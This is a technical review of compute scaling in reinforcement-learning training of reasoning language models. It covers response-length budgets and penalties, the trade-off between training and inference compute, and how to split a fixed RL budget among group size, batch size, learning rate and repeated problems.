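Khatri and colleagues tested whether longer answers help on hard problems by changing the generation budget. Their standard budget of about 14,000 tokens allows 12,000 for reasoning and 2,000 for the final solution. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with a budget of 32,000 tokens and fitted a sigmoid to each run.

| Budget | Asymptote A | Exponent B | Midpoint C_mid | 90% of the gain |
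|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 hours | about 8,000 hours |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 hours | about 36,000 hours |

Khatri and colleagues attribute the slower start to a later midpoint and a lower exponent. The midpoint is the main change, since the exponents are nearly equal. It came 4.4 times later, which shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. The length budget grew only 2.3 times, so longer answers alone probably don't account for the whole delay. The model may also have needed more updates to learn to use the extra length.

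The researchers conclude that a larger response-length budget raises the final level instead of merely trading speed for accuracy. But a gain of 0.035 between two single runs could be due to chance. The longer budget also did better on AIME, but that comparison uses the same two runs, so the uncertainty about the random seed remains.

Part of the gain could come from fewer truncated answers. In the standard runs, truncation stayed below 5 per cent for most of training, and in the long-budget run it soon fell below 2 per cent. If the difference was 3 percentage points and all the answers that were no longer truncated were correct, the pass rate would rise by 0.03. The real contribution is probably smaller, since the model often gets hard problems wrong even when it has room to finish.

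The budget test is better evidence that length improves accuracy than a curve in which the two rise together, because Khatri and colleagues changed the limit themselves. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 also suggests that length helps. Both results concern how long a model's responses can be on hard problems, so they are compatible with the finding that much of the growth in length on easy problems is wasted.

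### Length penalties and Muse Spark

A length penalty lowers the reward of long answers. In one test, Khatri and colleagues replaced ScaleRL's forced interruptions with a penalty on correct answers:

penalty = clip((14,000 − length)/2,000 − 1, −1, 0)

The clip function keeps the result between −1 and 0. An answer of up to 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses 0.5 and one of 14,000 loses 1, which cancels its reward for being correct. The penalty affects only answers near the limit, so it prevents extreme length without encouraging the model to shorten an answer of 8,000 tokens. Over 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty didn't perform better than interruptions.

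Meta penalised thinking time throughout Muse Spark's RL training. On some benchmarks, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. It then solved problems with far fewer reasoning tokens, before lengthening its answers again and reaching higher scores. Meta calls the change a phase transition.

A simple example shows how one fixed penalty could produce all three stages. Suppose training maximises the pass rate minus 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens:

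| Stage | Tokens per answer | Pass rate | Pass rate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| After lengthening | 8,000 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| After compression | 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| After lengthening again | 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Each change improves the last column. At first, longer reasoning gains more in accuracy than it loses to the penalty. Later, the model learns to do nearly the same work in half the tokens. It can then use more tokens on problems it still gets wrong, and the gain again exceeds the penalty. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why length alone is a poor guide to progress. Response length passes through 6,000 tokens three times, and the model has a different level of skill each time.

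The effect of a length penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. When the reward also scored the reasoning against written criteria but had no length penalty, answers grew without limit, with no matching gain in correctness. With the penalty, length stayed stable.

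### Steps and tokens as horizontal axes

If answers grow from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens during a run, the last step generates eight times as many tokens as the first. Compute grows by somewhat more than that, because the model attends to all earlier tokens when it generates each new one. A curve plotted against steps, however, gives both steps the same width.

The following example assumes 768 answers per step, an answer length that rises evenly over 1,000 steps, and a pass rate that rises 5 points with every doubling of steps.

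| Steps | Pass rate | Tokens generated so far | Points per tenfold increase in tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 40% | 0.14 billion | |
| 250 | 45% | 0.36 billion | 12.0 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.06 billion | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 3.46 billion | 9.7 |

Accuracy in this run rises in a straight line against the logarithm of steps, gaining 16.6 points per tenfold increase. Against the logarithm of tokens, the slope is lower and keeps falling, because the second half of the steps uses 69 per cent of the tokens. Doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 takes 3.3 times as many tokens in total.

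If response length grows as a power of the number of training steps, s^g, total tokens grow roughly as s^(1+g). A curve that is straight against the logarithm of steps is then also straight against the logarithm of tokens, but its slope is divided by 1 + g. For a sigmoid, the exponent B is divided by the same factor and the asymptote A stays the same. For example, if length doubles whenever the number of steps doubles, a B of 2 against steps becomes a B of 1 against tokens. The fitted efficiency of a recipe therefore depends partly on how fast its responses lengthen.

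When answers shrink during training, as Muse Spark's did during compression, later steps take less compute, and a curve plotted against steps understates the progress per token. Plotting against steps can also hide the benefit of a better loss. In the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, GRPO and Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy, so their curves against steps would look similar, but Dr. GRPO would look better in a plot against tokens.

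## How much inference compute a unit of training compute replaces

A developer who wants a higher score can train the model with more RL or let the finished model reason for longer on each question. The exchange rate between the two is the factor of inference compute that a given factor of extra RL compute saves at equal performance. Suppose the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of each:

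score = a + t log C_train + i log C_infer

Multiplying training compute by k adds t log k to the score, and dividing inference compute by m subtracts i log m. The two changes cancel when log m = (t/i) log k, so

m = k^(t/i)

If t is half of i, increasing training compute 100 times replaces a 100^0.5, or 10 times, increase in inference compute. Matching a 100 times increase in inference compute requires 100^2, or 10,000 times, the training compute.

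*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) models accuracy as a function of a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Any trade that leaves the sum unchanged leaves accuracy unchanged, so the exchange rate is the same whether the function is a line or a sigmoid. The guide illustrates this formula with schematic curves, not data. The formula fails if training makes longer reasoning more useful, because i, the weight on inference compute, then grows during training.

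### Training and search in Hex

Jones directly measured how training compute substitutes for search compute in 9×9 Hex. He trained AlphaZero agents with a search tree of 64 nodes, then tested saved snapshots with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. At equal Elo, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search compute, until the search reached its minimum of one node. The exponent is log10 15, or about 1.18, so 100 times the training compute replaces about 225 times the search compute. Jones was surprised that training could substitute for search so easily. He suggests that search has to solve only the case at hand, while training has to improve play across all cases.

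In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the experiment. They fitted strength as the sum of two S-curves, one in training compute and one in search nodes, so the amount of search that training replaces changes as agents improve. For weak agents, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 40-fold increase in search. For strong agents it replaced only about a fivefold increase, and near perfect play neither could replace the other.

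Villalobos and Atkinson expected that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute on most language tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in which a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many, to reach the same score on GPQA-Diamond.

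These comparisons use total training compute, and models with more of it are usually larger. If ten times the training compute means 3.2 times the parameters, each token takes 3.2 times the inference compute, and the saving shrinks from 14 times to 4.5 times. RL doesn't change a model's size, so comparisons between checkpoints of one RL run don't need this correction.

### Ord's estimate from the o1 plots

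Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated the exchange rate for RL from the two panels of OpenAI's o1 plot:

| | RL training panel | Inference panel |
|---|---|---|
| Range of compute | 100 times | 100 times |
| AIME score | 33% to 66% | 20% to 80% |
| Points per tenfold increase | 16.5 | 30 |
| Ord's estimate for going from 20% to 80% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The ratio of the slopes is 0.55, which Ord rounds to a half. With that rounding, ten times the RL compute has the same effect as about 3 times the inference compute. Without the rounding, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 4,300 times the RL compute, or 7,400 times with the slope he read from the o3 plot.

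Small errors in reading the plot have large effects because the exponent depends on the slopes. If Ord misread every endpoint by 3 percentage points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.72. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would then take between 600 and 80,000 times the RL compute.

Epoch AI objects to the unnumbered axes and the small number of points. The exchange rate depends only on ratios, so the axes don't need absolute numbers, and Ord found a version of the chart with relative numbers, which confirms that both axes span a factor of 100. The small number of points remains a problem, and so does the choice of recipe. If a better recipe doubled the RL slope, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the exponent would be 1.1, and 100 times the training compute would replace about 160 times the inference compute, which is not far from Jones's result.

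The RL curve also covers only AIME, so Ord compares the scores of o1 and o3 at different token counts as further evidence. o3 was trained with ten times the RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which gives an exponent of 0.48. This is better evidence than the two panels because it compares models at equal performance. But if o3 also had a better pretrained model, RL accounts for only part of the threefold reduction in tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA-Diamond. Ord points out that another tenfold increase in RL compute would fit this result, but GPT-5's RL compute isn't known, so the comparison can't be used to test the rate.

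Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation, which he equates with 100 times the pretraining compute. He cites two sources, Jones and Villalobos & Atkinson, for the claim that this increase in pretraining is equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute, then squares that figure to convert it to RL compute. Jones's measurement gives 225 times, which squares to about 50,000. In an earlier essay published by Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord interpreted the same two sources as equating 10 times the inference compute with 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. With that range, the required growth in RL compute is between ten thousand and a hundred million times.

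### Longer answers within the training curve

Ord's calculation treats the slope of the RL panel as t, the effect of training at a fixed answer length, although o1's answers may have grown longer along the panel. If inference compute per answer grows as C_train^h during training, the panel's slope is t + h × i. With the slopes of 16.5 and 30, the correction is large:

| Growth in inference per answer over the panel | Corrected t | Inference replaced by 100 times the training |
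|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 13 times |
| 3.2 times | 9 | 4 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 1.3 times |

If the answers became ten times longer, almost all the improvement on the training panel came from extra inference. Ord's estimate would then overstate the benefit of training, whereas Epoch AI's concern about the recipe is that the estimate understates it.

The gain from better use of the same tokens is hard to separate from the gain from using more of them. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes accuracy during training as

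accuracy = Σ P(L) × Acc(L)

where P(L) is the share of answers with length L and Acc(L) is the accuracy at that length. The paper uses the formula to explain how moving towards longer answers can raise accuracy while Acc(L) stays fixed. RL can change both, as in this invented example:

| | Short answers | Accuracy when short | Long answers | Accuracy when long | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
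| Before RL | 80% | 0.30 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| After RL | 30% | 0.40 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Overall accuracy would have risen to 0.37 if only the answer lengths had changed, so length seems to account for 0.05 of the 0.29 gain. But accuracy would have risen to 0.46 if only the accuracy at each length had changed, which leaves 0.15 of the gain for length. The two estimates differ because long answers became much more useful after RL.

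The same ambiguity affects *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, in which Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to longer reasoning. For example, he compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. On AIME, 3.6 Sonnet scored only slightly below 3.7 Sonnet's trend at the same number of tokens. 3.7 Sonnet could also use about 30 times as many tokens, which adds 44 points at 30 points per tenfold increase.

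This comparison measures the benefit of RL at the older model's short answer length, where that benefit is probably smallest. If the older model had gained little from 30 times as many tokens, RL would account for most of the 44 points in a comparison at the longer length. Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning productive, but argues that users still have to pay for the extra tokens.

### Fixing the token budget at evaluation

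A cleaner experiment would save checkpoints of one run after 1, 10 and 100 units of RL compute and test each on the same problems with budgets of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Plotting score against token budget gives one curve per checkpoint. The vertical gap between two curves is the gain from better use of the same tokens, and the rise along a curve is the gain from more tokens. The horizontal gap gives the exchange rate between training and inference compute. If the second checkpoint needs 4,000 tokens to reach a score that the first reaches with 12,000, then 10 times the RL compute has replaced 3 times the inference compute.

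*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which the evaluator sets the budget by cutting the reasoning off early or appending tokens that make the model continue. Cutting it off can be unfair to a model that has learned to reason at length, since the model might have planned differently for a short budget. *L1* (2025) instead uses RL to teach a model to work within a given length. The model used terms for drawing conclusions 2 to 10 times as often with 4,096 tokens as with 512, so it did adapt its reasoning to the budget. However, the extra training changes the checkpoint that the experiment is meant to measure.

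*Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close to the design needed to measure the exchange rate between training and inference compute. It sets a maximum token budget for each benchmark, from 600 on GSM8K to 2,000 on AIME, and tests at 0.1 to 1.3 times that maximum. Running the same tests on checkpoints trained with different amounts of RL compute would give the exchange rate.

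*DLER* (2025) trained reasoning models with no reward for answers over a fixed length. The average answer became over 70 per cent shorter with no loss of accuracy, so the training cut inference by more than a factor of 3. This is strong evidence that RL can make models use tokens more efficiently, but the training specifically rewarded brevity, and ordinary RL may save much less.

In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 per cent on a decision benchmark before RL, using about 2,100 tokens per answer. RL without a length penalty raised the score to 61.7 per cent but made the reasoning 40 per cent longer, so the effect of training is mixed with that of longer reasoning. The two are easier to separate in RL with a penalty beyond 2,048 tokens, where accuracy rose by 2.5 points on examples that had needed fewer than 512 tokens before RL and fell by 5.9 points on those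 that had needed 2,048 to 4,095. Training therefore did not make up for the lost tokens on examples that required long reasoning.

The formula for the exchange rate has no useful meaning on tasks where more inference doesn't improve the score, because i is then zero or negative. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found this in translation, where letting a model reason before answering increased its cost and slightly lowered its score. The formula also fails for tasks that a model can't solve with any amount of inference until it has had more RL. Epoch AI thinks that RL does make such tasks solvable, though it agrees with Ord that inference is often cheaper than more RL for tasks the model can already solve with enough inference.

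### How many queries pay for extra training

A developer pays for training once but for inference at every query. Let R be the RL compute so far, c the inference compute per query and r the exponent t/i. Multiplying RL compute by k costs (k − 1)R and saves c(1 − k^−r) per query, so the extra training pays for itself after

Q = (k − 1)R / (c(1 − k^−r))

queries. As an example, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^15 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Suppose it has had 10^23 FLOP of RL, and r is Ord's 0.5.

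| RL compute | Inference per query, before and after | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 1.00 to 0.32 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.3 billion |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 0.32 to 0.10 × 10^15 FLOP | 42 billion |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 0.10 to 0.03 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.3 trillion |

Each step needs 32 times as many queries to break even as the one before, because it uses ten times as much training compute and saves 3.2 times less inference compute per query. The exact exchange rate matters less for a single step, because even a very good rate can't save more than all the compute a query uses. The first step breaks even after 1.0 billion queries with Jones's exponent of 1.18, and after 2.1 billion with an exponent of 0.25.

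Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as saying the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. That would be 10 million of these queries a day, so the inference compute saved would equal the added training compute after 130 days for the first step and 11 years for the second. The figure predates reasoning models, and current volumes are probably much higher.

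Epoch AI also derives the split between training and inference that uses the least total compute for a given level of performance. Raising training compute T by 1 per cent adds 0.01T and saves about 0.01 × r × I, where I is all the inference compute over the model's lifetime. Total compute is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at T = r × I. With r = 0.5, a third of the combined compute should go to training, and with Jones's value of 1.18, 54 per cent should. Here T covers only RL, since the developer has already done the pretraining.

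*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted pretraining and inference compute together, using 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. When the compute for sampling repeated answers was counted, the best model was much smaller, and trained on far more data, than the Chinchilla law recommends. A similar joint fit for RL would remove the need to compare slopes from two separate panels, as Ord did.

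Falling inference costs make extra training harder to recoup. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. If the cost of each query falls fivefold a year even without the extra training, the first step in the example breaks even after about 200 days instead of 130. The second never does at a constant 10 million queries a day, because all future savings together equal the savings on only 2.3 billion queries at today's cost.

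Epoch AI uses the same trend to argue that the inference burden Ord describes may not last. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects instead that models may use more tokens because they take on larger tasks. If a task would take a person ten times as long, a model can reasonably use ten times the compute on it, and the cost relative to human labour stays the same. Redwood Research suspects that this describes most progress in 2025, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. A reader of the post suggested testing the idea by comparing the doubling times of inference costs and task length.

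## Dividing a fixed RL budget

A developer with a fixed RL compute budget can use it for more update steps, more problems per step, more answers to each problem or a larger model. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* (March 2026), Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept the model fixed and studied how to divide the sampling budget among the other three. They write the budget as C = B_p × n × M, where B_p is the number of problems per step, n is the number of answers per problem and M is the number of update steps. With C fixed, raising one of these numbers means lowering another.

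A budget of 1,048,576 rollouts, for example, pays for either of these runs on a set of 6,000 problems:

| | 8 answers per problem | 512 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per step | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per step | 256 | 16,384 |
| Update steps | 4,096 | 64 |
| Passes through the problem set | 22 | 0.34 |
| Chance of a mixed group at a pass rate of 1% | 8% | 99% |

If the pass rate stayed at 1 per cent, each run would sample about 10,500 correct answers. With 8 answers per problem, nearly every correct answer would be the only one in its group. The model would learn from each one straight away and improve before sampling later answers. With 512 answers per problem, each group would contain about five correct ones and each update would average over far more evidence, but the run would end without reaching two-thirds of the problems.

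### Matching the learning rate to the batch

The two runs need different learning rates, which set the size of each update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that 10^−6 worked well for 1,024 answers per step. They tried three rules for a batch eight times as large, or 8,192 answers. Keeping the rate constant made learning slow, and multiplying it by 8 made training unstable. Multiplying it by √8, or about 2.8, worked best. By this square-root rule, the 8-answer run gets a rate of 0.5 × 10^−6 and the 512-answer run gets 4 × 10^−6.

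A rough calculation shows why the rule makes sense. Averaging over 64 times as many answers reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of √64, or 8. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales its updates to a roughly constant size, so the cleaner gradient makes about 8 times as much of each step useful. If the learning rate is also 8 times as high, each step makes 64 times the progress, which makes up for taking 1/64 as many steps. The argument works only while random error dominates the gradient. Beyond that point, more averaging helps little, and the run with fewer steps falls behind.

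In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 4,853 mathematics problems with 8 answers per problem. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, runs with batches of 512 to 8,192 answers had nearly the same AIME scores after the same number of training answers. Runs with batches of 16,384 and 32,768 didn't follow the same curve. When the team doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more answers to reach the target score.

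A larger batch can save time even when it doesn't save rollouts, because chips generate many rollouts at once more efficiently. According to Li and colleagues, the larger batch is faster if rollouts per second increase by a larger factor than the number of rollouts needed. With the learning rate adjusted, larger batches reduced the time to reach the target by up to 29 per cent on the same hardware. Without the adjustment, the larger batch was slower overall, and the hardware would have had to process rollouts more than 1.67 times as fast to break even.

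### How the best number of answers changes with the budget

The *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the experiments used the Qwen2.5 model, with separate sets of 6,000 easy and 5,000 hard problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tried 32 to 1,024 problems per step and 8 to 2,048 answers per problem (n), with at most 65,536 answers per step on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard one. They took the best n at each budget from the upper edge of their fitted curves.

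With 32 problems per step, the best number of answers per problem, n, rose with the budget on both sets. On the easy set it stopped rising at 512, and larger values up to 2,048 didn't do better. On the hard set it stopped at a lower value, and an n of 512 gave a worse final result. The best n is close to a sigmoid function of the budget when both are on logarithmic scales.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that the best n has to level off when the model and the problems are fixed, because more sampling can't replace new problems. Their data support this. When they cut the easy set to 500 problems, the best n stopped rising at 256, and runs with 512 overfitted: they kept improving on the training problems while getting worse on others.

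Batch size may also contribute to the levelling-off. With 32 problems per step, 512 answers per problem make a batch of 16,384, the size at which Li and colleagues' runs stopped following the common curve. A run with 2,048 answers per problem gets only 16 updates from a million rollouts, so it might need a much larger budget to show any advantage. The levelling-off is therefore good evidence about the budgets studied but weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

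### Reliable answers and rare successes

More answers per problem help in different ways on the two sets. Cheng, Xie and colleagues measured best@4 (also called pass@4) and worst@4, the share of problems where all four answers are correct. For a problem with pass rate p, worst@4 is p^4.

| Change in pass rate | best@4 | worst@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
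| Hard problem, 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

On an easy problem, the model already finds a correct answer in most groups of four answers, so nearly all the room for improvement is in reliability. On a hard problem, the gain comes from finding a correct answer at all. The experiments fit this pattern, since the best n for worst@4 was larger than the best n for best@4 on the easy set and smaller on the hard set.

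A smaller n worked better overall on the hard set, even though rare successes need more attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that a large n uses much of the budget on problems that the model still never solves, while a smaller n allows more updates on problems that it sometimes solves. They also used an even harder set, where the model had failed all 128 attempts at every problem. On that set, 256 answers per problem led to more problems being solved at least once, but 64 gave the best worst@4, so a developer has to choose between solving more problems occasionally and solving fewer reliably.

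A simple theory predicts that a large n should be a poor use of compute. For a single problem, Cheng, Xie and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining error after t updates:

error ≤ A/(n × t) + B/t

Here A and B are constants, with A much larger than B. The A term depends only on the product n × t, so it is the same for both runs in the first table. The B term depends only on the number of updates and is 64 times as large for the 512-answer run. The theory therefore predicts that more updates are better, but in the experiments more answers worked better at large budgets.

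Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the conflict to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. They compared runs with n = 8 and n = 128 at equal compute. By the end of the 8-answer run on the easy set, the model solved many problems almost every time and some almost never, although it had solved all of them at least 30 per cent of the time before RL. It improved more evenly in the 128-answer run. These results fit interference well, but they don't show that uneven progress caused the lower average reward.

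The researchers also tested whether a large group helps by giving a more accurate average reward to compare each answer with. With 128 problems per step, one run sampled 256 answers per problem to calculate the average but trained on only 64 of them. It did no better than a run that sampled 64, and a run that trained on all 256 beat both, so a more accurate average is not the main benefit. The researchers credit broader exploration, but the best run also had a batch four times as large for each update, so less gradient noise could also explain the result.

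### Why ScaleRL found no difference

Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt with the total batch fixed at 768, so more answers per prompt meant fewer prompts. The last column below comes from their fitted parameters.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts per step | Asymptote A | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | about 6,300 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | about 8,000 |
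| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | about 8,200 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | about 8,500 |

The asymptotes show no trend, and their differences could be due to chance. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the choice is secondary at moderate batch sizes, but say clearer differences may appear with batches of 2,000 or more.

The two studies varied different things. In the main *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, each step used 32 problems, so going from 8 to 512 answers per problem also raised the batch from 256 to 16,384 answers. Some of the benefit credited to more answers per problem may therefore come from the larger batch, which also raised the asymptote in ScaleRL.

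Cheng, Xie and colleagues also ran tests with a fixed batch. With 8,192 answers per step on the easy set, the best n still increased with the number of updates, so batch size can't fully explain the increase. At n = 8, each step covers 1,024 problems, and a run goes through the whole set in six steps. At n = 512, this takes 375 steps. A short run therefore needs many problems per step to see most of the set, while a long run can cover it with fewer problems per step and more answers to each. On the hard set, the pattern was irregular, and at intermediate lengths adding problems was sometimes better than adding answers.

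The range of n tested probably explains much of the remaining difference. On the easy set, changing n moved the validation reward by 9.2 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for changing the number of problems. If the 9.2 per cent were spread evenly over the six doublings from 8 to 512, the two doublings in ScaleRL's test, from 8 to 32, would account for about 3 per cent, and two identical ScaleRL runs can differ by that much. On the hard set, the total effect of n was only 3.1 per cent, so a test over ScaleRL's range would have had little chance of detecting it.

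Other studies also find that the number of answers per problem has little effect over a narrow range. Li and colleagues compared 8 with 16 answers per problem at total batches of 1,024 and 2,048 and got similar curves. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured how closely GRPO's gradient matched a more accurate estimate from many more answers. In mathematics, groups of 16 scored within 0.02 of the best group size, where 1 is perfect alignment. That test covered single updates, so it can't show whether small differences accumulate over a run.

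Studies agree less on whether the best n grows with the budget. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that it does, which supports the *IsoCompute Playbook*. The theoretical analysis in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a best group size that depends on the model and the data but not on the budget. In the paper's experiments on MATH, the best size was mostly 64 but rose to 128 at larger budgets. The paper tentatively attributes this rise to the limited number of problems, which the theory does not account for. *SALT* (2026) reports diminishing returns for GRPO and DAPO as groups grew from 2 to 256 under a fixed rollout budget, and attributes them to gradients that cancel each other out.

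All these tests give every problem the same number of answers. *CERO* (2026) instead sets the number separately for each problem in each round, and assumes that each additional answer to the same problem is worth less than the one before. If that is right, a developer should move rollouts away from problems that have already had many, and no single n is best for the whole set.

### Larger batches and a larger model

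In ScaleRL, a batch of 2,048 answers overtook the standard 768 only late in a long run. Raising the batch size from 512 to 768 hardly changed the asymptote (0.605 against 0.610).

Some of the larger batch's delay may be avoidable. Khatri and colleagues list a single learning rate, 5 × 10^−7. If they kept it for the batch of 2,048, it was about 40 per cent below what the square-root rule recommends. At Li and colleagues' penalty of 67 per cent per doubling, this increase in batch size would roughly double the number of answers needed, but the midpoint came 4.3 times later. The penalty comes from one doubling on a different model, so this is only a rough guide. Repeating the ScaleRL run with an adjusted rate would show how much of the delay is due to the batch size itself.

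Using a larger model had a bigger effect than any change to the sampling. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. This is a strong reason for a developer who can choose between existing models to try the larger one before extending a run on the smaller one.

The factor of six leaves out the extra compute for pretraining Scout and for running it after training. The two runs also seem to have used different batch sizes, since Scout's took about 7 GPU-hours per step and the 8B model's took 13.5, even though Scout uses more compute per token. The 8B run used the batch size of 2,048, which slows early progress, so a comparison with equal batch sizes might give a smaller factor.

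Each step on a larger model takes more compute, so a smaller model can perform better at a fixed budget. This is why Tan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model outperformed their 72-billion-parameter one at small budgets.

### Repeating the same problems

More update steps also mean more passes through the training problems. Tan and colleagues tested how much this repetition hurts by training 7-billion-parameter base and instruct models on smaller and smaller subsets, repeating each subset enough times to keep the number of updates fixed. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty, and each run went from easy problems to hard ones. The final error rate barely changed with up to 25 repeats. It rose somewhat with more, and at 100 the models clearly overfitted.

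A run with 50,000 problem visits would need only 2,000 different problems if each were repeated 25 times, and 500 if each were repeated 100 times. A developer with a few thousand good problems may therefore gain little from collecting more for a run of that length. The 8-answer run at the start of this section would make 22 passes through 6,000 problems, within the safe range. With only 500 problems, it would make 262 passes, far beyond the point where Tan and colleagues saw overfitting.

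The result doesn't mean that every extra pass helps. In the MATH run by Chen and colleagues, the held-out score stopped improving after the fifth of 20 passes. Tan and colleagues compared old problems with new ones for the same number of updates, while Chen and colleagues measured the effect of further updates on old problems. Repeating problems can therefore do no worse than using new ones and still not improve the score, if new problems wouldn't have improved it by then either.

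### Splitting compute between search, learning and feedback

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the budget by activity instead of by rollouts. Total compute is the sum of search (generating answers), learning (updating the model) and feedback (running a reward model, if there is one), and ρ is the share that goes to learning. The experiments used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters.

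For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs had a ρ of about 0.72 with rule-based rewards and about 0.44 with a process reward model, a second network that scores the steps of the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the reward model itself uses part of the budget, so the lower ρ doesn't mean that process rewards require less learning.

The accounting may explain both numbers. Their formula counts an update of the added parameters as slightly more than 85 per cent of a full update. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for generation and 6 for a full update, a run that trains once on each answer uses about 5.1 FLOP per parameter for learning and 2 for search. Its ρ is therefore 5.1/7.1, or 0.72. A reward model with 7 billion parameters adds 2 × 7/3, or 4.7, which lowers ρ to 0.43. These shares would be the same for good and bad runs, so a developer shouldn't treat 0.72 or 0.44 as a target.

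Wilhelm and Kao's own checks also give little support for a best ρ. A constant predicted left-out runs better on average than any curve that depended on ρ. They also proposed choosing the split from a small grid of pilot runs, but the runs chosen this way didn't improve on the best reward in the grid. Their largest budget, about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, is roughly a twentieth of the compute for one update of an 8-billion-parameter model on 768 long answers.

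Their advice to report the three quantities separately is still useful. At equal compute, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14 updates, while the smallest model got 65. A developer who sees only the total compute can't tell whether a large model did badly because of its size or because it had so few updates.

### Which rules carry over to other settings

The square-root rule for the learning rate has good support. Two groups found it works on different Qwen models, and Li and colleagues also found it suitable for an internal Tencent model trained with PPO. It is reasonable to use the rule up to about 8,000 answers per step and to retest it beyond that.

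The advice to raise n at larger budgets also holds for other models, but the best value of n differs. On Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, larger groups beat n = 8 at high compute, but on easy problems the validation reward levelled off or fell at n = 128, well below the 512 that suited Qwen2.5. PPO and CISPO showed broadly the same trend as GRPO, though Cheng, Xie and colleagues didn't retune the settings much for either. They recommend fitting the best n for one's own model and problems, then using the smallest number of problems per step that keeps training stable and putting the rest of the budget into more steps. For a run with a batch near 768, the ScaleRL results suggest that anything from 8 to 32 answers per problem is adequate.

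The limit of about 25 repeats comes from experiments on mathematics problems with two models of the same size, so a developer should treat it as a starting point and watch the held-out pass rate for overfitting. The mix of problems can matter as much as their number. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had never solved, it became much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the unsolved problems with easy ones prevented most of that loss and only slightly reduced performance on the hard problems.
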